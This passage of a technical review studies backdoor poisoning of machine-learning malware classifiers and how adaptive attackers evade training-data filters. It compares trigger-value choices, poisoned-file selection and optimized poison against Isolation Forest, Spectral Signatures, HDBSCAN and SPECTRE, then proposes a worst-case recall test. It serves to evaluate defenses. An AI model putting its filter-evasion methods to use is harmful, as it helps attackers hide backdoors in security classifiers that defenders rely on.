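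Many families are too small to scan properly. Nearly half the families in EMBER2024 have five files or fewer, and almost any search will find a few changes that get five similar files past a classifier. An attacker might also plant the backdoor before releasing the malware, and then the defender has no samples of the family.

The same averaging can hide a backdoor that protects only part of a family. Suppose a family has 200 known files and the backdoor protects 40 of them. The trigger then works on 20% of the family, so a scan for triggers that work on nearly all of it will miss the backdoor. The defender could lower the threshold to 20%, but many more harmless combinations of features would then qualify.

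Splitting a family would probably cause a problem for the attacker too. Backdoors for families that resemble other malware, such as Cussul, tend to work on that other malware as well, and the sub-families of one family should resemble each other even more closely. A trigger meant for 40 files might therefore also work on most of the family's other 160, and the family scan could then find it.

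## How do the numbers change when the attacker expects a filter?

Recall can fall sharply when the attacker expects a filter. On EMBER 2018, Utomo and colleagues changed only the values in a trigger, and Isolation Forest's recall fell from 99.71% to 1.13%. Before any filtering, the changed attack was somewhat weaker but still got 79% of malware past the classifier.

The poison was not tuned against Isolation Forest or any other filter, so this is a mild case of an attacker expecting a filter. Studies of better-informed attackers mostly used photographs, emails and film reviews instead of malware.

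*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that no defense can separate poisoned samples from clean ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. Isolation Forest works only if the poisoned samples are unusual, and Activation Clustering works only if a network represents poisoned and clean samples differently. An attacker who knows what a filter assumes can try to violate that assumption.

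### Three degrees of anticipation

An attacker who knows only that somebody may look for odd files does best to blend in generally, by giving the poisoned files values that ordinary files have. Severi and colleagues' Combined trigger does this, and the less conspicuous triggers from Utomo and colleagues do no more than that.

Other attackers know what type of filter to expect, but not its settings or the defender's data, and design the poison to evade that type. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this for filters that compare a network's internal representations of images. Jigsaw Puzzle is similar, but it breaks an assumption behind tests like STRIP and MNTD rather than one behind filters of training data. Splitting a family to get past a family-by-family scan would be another example.

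The best-informed attackers have the defender's filter, or a close copy, and optimize the poison until it passes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied this case with spam and film reviews. Tian and colleagues gave a malware attacker similar knowledge by letting the attacker prepare poison on compressed features, but compression changes the data without removing any files.

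### Changing only the trigger's values

Utomo and colleagues trained LightGBM on 120,000 files from EMBER 2018 and 208,000 from the 64-bit Windows part of EMBER2024. Half the files in each set were benign, and the poisoning rate was 1%. They chose the trigger's features once for each dataset, 17 for EMBER 2018 and 19 for EMBER2024, then compared eight ways of choosing values for those features.

Three of those ways are the rare-value, neutral-value and Combined triggers from Severi and colleagues. Three of the new ones are also worth following:

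- The co-occurring trigger (CorrCountAbsSHAP in the paper) uses neutral values that also appear together in real files.
- The 95th-percentile trigger (Quantile95) gives each feature a value near the top of its usual range.
- The prototype trigger (BenignPrototype) takes its values from representative benign files.

The next table shows results for poison placed in benign files that resemble malware. "Success" is the attack success rate before filtering, and "recall" is for Isolation Forest. Each figure is a mean with its standard deviation. "Left" is the number of poisoned files out of every 1,000 that the filter would miss.

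| Trigger | EMBER 2018: success | Recall | Left | EMBER2024: success | Recall | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | 97.94 ± 0.58% | 100.00 ± 0.00% | 0 | 99.14 ± 0.06% | 100.00 ± 0.00% | 0 |
| Neutral-value | 98.87 ± 0.21% | 99.71 ± 0.41% | 3 | 99.04 ± 0.00% | 100.00 ± 0.00% | 0 |
| Combined | 86.86 ± 1.07% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 1,000 | 72.34 ± 17.51% | 2.57 ± 0.44% | 974 |
| Co-occurring | 79.33 ± 18.94% | 1.13 ± 1.12% | 989 | 98.85 ± 0.59% | 10.34 ± 3.13% | 897 |
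| 95th-percentile | 93.74 ± 1.76% | 6.33 ± 5.07% | 937 | 92.73 ± 5.78% | 29.09 ± 1.77% | 709 |
| Prototype | 42.66 ± 17.93% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 1,000 | 67.19 ± 19.93% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 1,000 |

Isolation Forest flagged a fixed 2% of the samples, so removing the same share at random would have caught about 20 of every 1,000 poisoned files. With the co-occurring trigger, Isolation Forest caught fewer than that on EMBER 2018 and about five times as many on EMBER2024. The 95th-percentile trigger was easier to catch on both datasets, but most of its poisoned files would still have stayed in the training set.

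The other two ways of choosing values favor those that push a file's score towards benign. Isolation Forest still caught 79–99% of that poison, presumably because the combinations of values were unusual.

The Combined trigger, which dates from 2020, was enough to beat Isolation Forest on EMBER 2018. The filter had lower recall against it than against the newer co-occurring trigger, and the Combined trigger also succeeded more often. On EMBER2024, the co-occurring trigger succeeded 98.85% of the time, compared with 72.34% for the Combined trigger, though the filter's recall was somewhat higher against the co-occurring trigger.

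The results for the 95th-percentile trigger may slightly overstate how well a real attack would work. Utomo and colleagues also tried the 5th and 50th percentiles and reported the 95th because it gave the strongest and most consistent results, but a real attacker might have to guess which percentile to use.

### Two other filters

Spectral Signatures and HDBSCAN showed the same pattern. Utomo and colleagues report recall for these two defenses as ranges across both datasets, again with the poison in malware-like files.

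| Filter | Recall, rare- and neutral-value | Left per 1,000 | Recall, co-occurring and 95th-percentile | Left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 64.13–76.75% | About 230–360 | 26.50–43.70% | 563–735 |
| Spectral Signatures | 58.71–97.67% | 23–413 | 0.79–9.81% | 902–992 |

Spectral Signatures removed 2% of the samples, so random removal would have caught about 2% of the poisoned ones. Its recall against the less conspicuous triggers ranged from below that level to about five times it. HDBSCAN didn't remove a fixed share. Its settings allowed clusters as small as 0.5% of the data, ignored any above 10%, and kept each file with a probability of at least 0.2. Readers can't judge its recall of 26.50–43.70% without knowing how many clean files it removed. Severi and colleagues' version discarded 31–46% of clean benign files, and if this one did too, it may have done no better than random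 removal.

On EMBER 2018, running all three filters together would catch at most about 60% of the poisoned files for either trigger, even if no two filters caught the same file. The defender would also lose the clean files that each filter discards.

### How much the runs differed

Some of these averages come from runs with very different results. The co-occurring trigger's success rate on EMBER 2018 averaged 79.33% with a standard deviation of 18.94 percentage points, so that average is a rough estimate. Its success rate on EMBER2024 barely varied.

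Utomo and colleagues state that they repeated each condition three times, but their recall figures fit two runs better. If 1% means 1% of the whole training set, each EMBER 2018 run had 1,200 poisoned files. One reported recall, 3.63%, matches 87 of the 2,400 poisoned files in two runs, but no whole number of files out of the 3,600 in three runs rounds to it. Every recall figure in the two main tables fits two runs, with 2,080 poisoned files on EMBER2024. If 1% instead means 1% of the benign class, the figures fit neither two runs nor three.

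This is inferred from rounding, but it is probably what the 1% refers to. We can also use it to reconstruct the individual runs. Isolation Forest would have caught 23 of 1,200 files with the co-occurring trigger in one EMBER 2018 run and 4 in the other, compared with about 24 expected by chance in each. With the 95th-percentile trigger, it would have caught 119 and 33.

### Choosing which files carry the trigger

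The attacker also chooses which benign files to poison. In *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed poisoning benign files that resemble malware. This makes the trigger more useful to the classifier during training, as does Tian and colleagues' choice of atypical files.

Utomo and colleagues tested this idea by comparing randomly chosen files with malware-like ones. Each cell lists the figure for random files first, then the figure for malware-like files.

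| Trigger | EMBER 2018: success | EMBER 2018: recall | EMBER2024: success | EMBER2024: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-value | 69.68% → 98.87% | 100.00% → 99.71% | 15.42% → 99.04% | 100.00% → 100.00% |
| Combined | 46.87% → 86.86% | 0.08% → 0.00% | 7.24% → 72.34% | 1.23% → 2.57% |
| Co-occurring | 28.75% → 79.33% | 3.63% → 1.13% | 11.38% → 98.85% | 2.81% → 10.34% |
| 95th-percentile | 45.55% → 93.74% | 26.33% → 6.33% | 9.71% → 92.73% | 22.79% → 29.09% |

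The choice of files greatly affected the success rate on EMBER2024, where no trigger succeeded more than about 17% of the time with randomly chosen files. On EMBER 2018, selecting the files instead of choosing them at random raised the success rate by 29 to 51 percentage points for the triggers in the table.

The choice of files largely determined whether the backdoor worked, but its effect on detection was smaller and less consistent. Recall against the two new triggers fell on EMBER 2018 and rose on EMBER2024. Whether the filter found the backdoor depended largely on the choice of values.

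The comparison also helps separate the effect of poisoning from ordinary evasion. Both columns use the same trigger, so the success rate with random files is a rough upper limit on what the trigger could do without poison, assuming that poison in random files doesn't weaken the attack. For the co-occurring trigger on EMBER2024, that limit is about 11 points of its 98.85% success. The limit is looser for the Combined trigger on EMBER 2018, at about 47 of 87 points.

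Poisoning malware-like files could make the attack easier to detect with a filter that uses loss. A clean classifier would tend to give such files a high loss, because they look malicious but are labeled benign. The cluster-based filter in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* discards clusters with high loss, so it might catch poison that Isolation Forest misses. But the trigger's values might lower the loss, and Utomo and colleagues didn't test this kind of filter.

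### From a recall figure to a working attack

Utomo and colleagues measured attack success before filtering and didn't retrain on the filtered data. When Isolation Forest leaves 989 of every 1,000 poisoned files, the attack probably works about as well as before. The outcome is harder to predict when HDBSCAN leaves 563, since it may also remove many clean files. The neutral-value trigger, which had a 98.87% success rate before filtering, would probably stop working, because only three or four of its 1,200 poisoned files would remain and LightGBM seems to need far more.

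They also changed feature vectors without building any programs. They restricted the triggers to features that an attacker can plausibly modify, which makes these results more realistic than those from tests that allow changes to any feature. But changing one of these features in a real program may still break the program or force other features to change.

None of the attacks used a filter's output to choose the poison. An attacker who had that output could still use the same co-occurring trigger, or could find something harder to detect. The 1.13% recall is therefore best read as an upper bound on this filter's recall against attackers willing to accept about 79% success.

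### Poison designed around a type of filter

Qi and colleagues tested four filters that rely on a network representing poisoned and clean images as separate groups. Their attacks aim to reduce this separation in two ways. Some images with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network has to use the trigger in combination with the rest of the image. The training images also contain weakened and varied versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full-strength version only on the finished model.

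The main experiments used 150 mislabelled images, about 0.3% of the 50,000 training photographs, plus the correctly labelled ones. The table compares six ordinary attacks with two adaptive ones. Before filtering, the adaptive attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image succeeded 76.5% of the time, and the one that adds small patches succeeded 97.5% of the time.

| Filter | Recall, six ordinary attacks | Recall, blended and patch | Clean images removed, blended and patch | Success after filtering, blended and patch |
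|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 13.3%, 10.0% | 4.5%, 4.5% | 62.0%, 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 76.0%, 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0%, 0% | 1.2%, 0% | 78.2%, 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 6.9%, 0% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 69.0%, 94.8% |

SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics (methods that a few extreme samples can't easily distort), gives the clearest result. It caught nearly all the poison from every ordinary attack while discarding 0.2% of clean images, but it caught almost none of the poison from the adaptive attacks. Spectral Signatures still did two to three times better than chance against the adaptive attacks, but that wasn't enough to stop either one.

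Adding correctly labelled trigger images helped the blended attack evade SPECTRE but made it less successful. Without these images, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time before filtering, and SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the poison. With 200 of them, SPECTRE caught none of the poison, and the attack's success rate fell to 74.1%. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%.

When Qi and colleagues cut an ordinary blended attack from 150 poisoned images to 50, or 0.1% of the training set, SPECTRE still caught 84% of the poisoned images, so using few of them was not enough to hide this attack. Using few poisoned images did help the adaptive attacks, which became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

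A clean-label malware attacker can't copy this design directly, because it depends on giving most or some of the poison a false label. The attacker may also gain little from it, since Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering already failed on a small network trained on botnet traffic, where nobody had designed the poison to evade them. The result is still a warning for malware defenses, because near-perfect recall on six different attacks didn't predict recall on attacks that broke the filter's assumption.

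### Poison optimized against the filter itself

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They justify this as a worst case that a secure system should withstand. The attacker adds samples with any labels to make a linear classifier wrong as often as possible, but uses no trigger, so this is not a backdoor attack.

The defender uses one of five filters and removes the most suspicious 5% of each class. The filters measure:

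- the distance from the class average
- the distance from the class average along the line between the two classes
- the loss under a model trained on all the data
- how poorly a few main directions of variation describe the sample
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor

Each filter gives a sample x with label y an anomaly score s(x, y) and keeps the sample only if s(x, y) < τ, where τ is the cut-off for that class. The attacker looks for the most damaging poison that scores below the cut-offs of the two filters based on class averages and, in two of the three attacks, the loss filter. For the rest, the attacker places poisoned samples close together, so that each has near neighbors and looks normal.

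Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. Each filter removed more samples than the attacker had added, so removing too few wasn't the main problem. Koh and colleagues ran each attack against all five filters and scored it by the lowest error rate it caused, so the damage was at least this large against every filter.

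Attacks from earlier work ignored filters and failed against them. When the defender used a loss filter on the spam data, an attack that did not account for it caused an error rate of only 10.0%. After Koh and colleagues added a limit on the loss, the improved attack raised the error rate to 23.7%.

How well a filter resists optimized poison depends partly on the data, perhaps because it is harder to make harmful samples look ordinary when the classes are well separated. One attack had no appreciable effect on a dataset of two handwritten digits, and it raised the error rate on photographs of dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters protect the digit classifier against any attack at low poisoning rates.

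The loss filter also benefited when the attacker had wrong information about the defender. It significantly reduced the damage when the defender trained for only one pass through the data or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters. A filter that depends on the trained model may therefore be harder to anticipate than one that depends only on the data, and an attacker with public malware data may be able to approximate Isolation Forest quite well.

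Placing poison close together evades a filter based on nearest-neighbor distance, but it creates the kind of dense group that HDBSCAN is designed to find. None of the five filters treats density as suspicious, so a defender could make evasion harder by combining filters with opposite assumptions. However, the Combined trigger shows that an attacker can sometimes evade both by hiding poison among groups of real files.

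It is hard to tell whether a malware attacker would do better or worse than these attackers. A backdoor needs to change the classifier's output only for files with the trigger, which should take less poison than raising the overall error rate. But a clean-label attacker can't choose labels, can modify only a few features and has to deliver working programs.

### How often researchers test for anticipation

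In the introduction to their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues write that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them. But they also count about 58% of the 183 defenses as considering an adaptive attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. The count doesn't measure how demanding those tests were, and an attacker who optimizes against the filter is a much harder test than one who tries to blend in.

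The review also shows that little of this literature resembles the malware problem. Most of the attacks in these evaluations use false labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. The most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5%, and only about 5% of the papers test 0.5%. Defenses that work before training and hybrid methods together make up less than 5% of the total, although the review classes some filters, including Spectral Signatures, as defenses that work during training.

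Only nine of the 183 papers measure how conspicuous the attacks are, so for the rest, a reader can't easily tell whether a defense beat a well-hidden attack or an obvious one. In their own tests on images, Abad and colleagues found that three methods for spotting backdoored models could detect some older attacks but missed successful versions of the clean-label attack Narcissus.

A filter with a mathematical guarantee could in principle withstand attackers who expect it. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, prove conditions under which their detector will identify a poisoned sample, but they assume the attacker changes labels, and they tested the detector on neural networks trained on five image datasets. Their results therefore don't establish a guarantee for clean-label poison in malware data or for boosted trees.

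### A fair test

A filter's recall against one attack says little about its recall against an attacker who can choose among several. A fairer figure is the lowest recall over all the tested attacks that still work:

worst-case recall = lowest r(a) among attacks a with s(a) ≥ S

Here r(a) is the filter's recall against attack a, and s(a) is the attack's success rate after the defender filters the data and retrains. S is a success rate the testers set in advance, such as 50%.

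The condition on s(a) excludes attacks that succeed too rarely to be useful. On EMBER 2018, for example, the prototype trigger in randomly chosen files had a recall of 0.04% but succeeded only 5.81% of the time. The condition also excludes attacks that the filter has stopped. If no attack reaches S, the filter has passed the test, and the testers should report the highest success rate that remains.

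Utomo and colleagues' results show how much the headline result changes when the attacker expects a filter. The table uses success before filtering because they don't report success after it. This is a reasonable substitute for the triggers listed, since Isolation Forest left at least 89% of their poisoned samples in place.

| Required success (S) | EMBER 2018: worst-case recall | EMBER2024: worst-case recall |
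|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00% (Combined) | 0.00% (prototype) |
| 75% | 0.00% (Combined) | 10.34% (co-occurring) |
| 90% | 6.33% (95th-percentile) | 10.34% (co-occurring) |

A study that tested only the rare-value and neutral-value triggers in malware-like files would have reported recall of at least 99.7% on both datasets.

The clean removal rate has to be the same for every attack, or the defender could raise the worst-case recall by discarding more files for difficult attacks. The testers should also report the chance level next to the worst-case recall.

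Recall shouldn't be the only figure reported, because an attack can still succeed after a filter catches most of the poison, as one did in Li and colleagues' image-text tests. The highest value of s(a) would show such a failure, and the number of poisoned files left would help explain it.

Taking a minimum also introduces a bias, because the lowest average partly reflects luck when testers try many attacks a few times each. They can correct for this by choosing the worst attack from one set of runs and measuring its recall on a new set. The large differences between runs on EMBER 2018 suggest that two or three repetitions are too few.

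Adding attacks to the test can only lower the worst-case recall or leave it unchanged. The worst-case recall over five attacks is therefore an upper limit on the filter's recall against a determined attacker, and testing more attacks tightens that limit. Testers should report separate results for attackers who blend in generally, those who know the type of filter and those who have the filter itself. The gaps between the three results would show how much the defender gains by keeping the filter secret.

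All the attackers should face the same limits on how many files they can poison, which features they can change and how often they can query the filter. Otherwise a low recall might come from an unrealistic attacker instead of a weak filter. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend tuning each defense with equal effort. Testers can publish the recall, the removal rate and the attackers' limits without publishing the poisoned files that got through.
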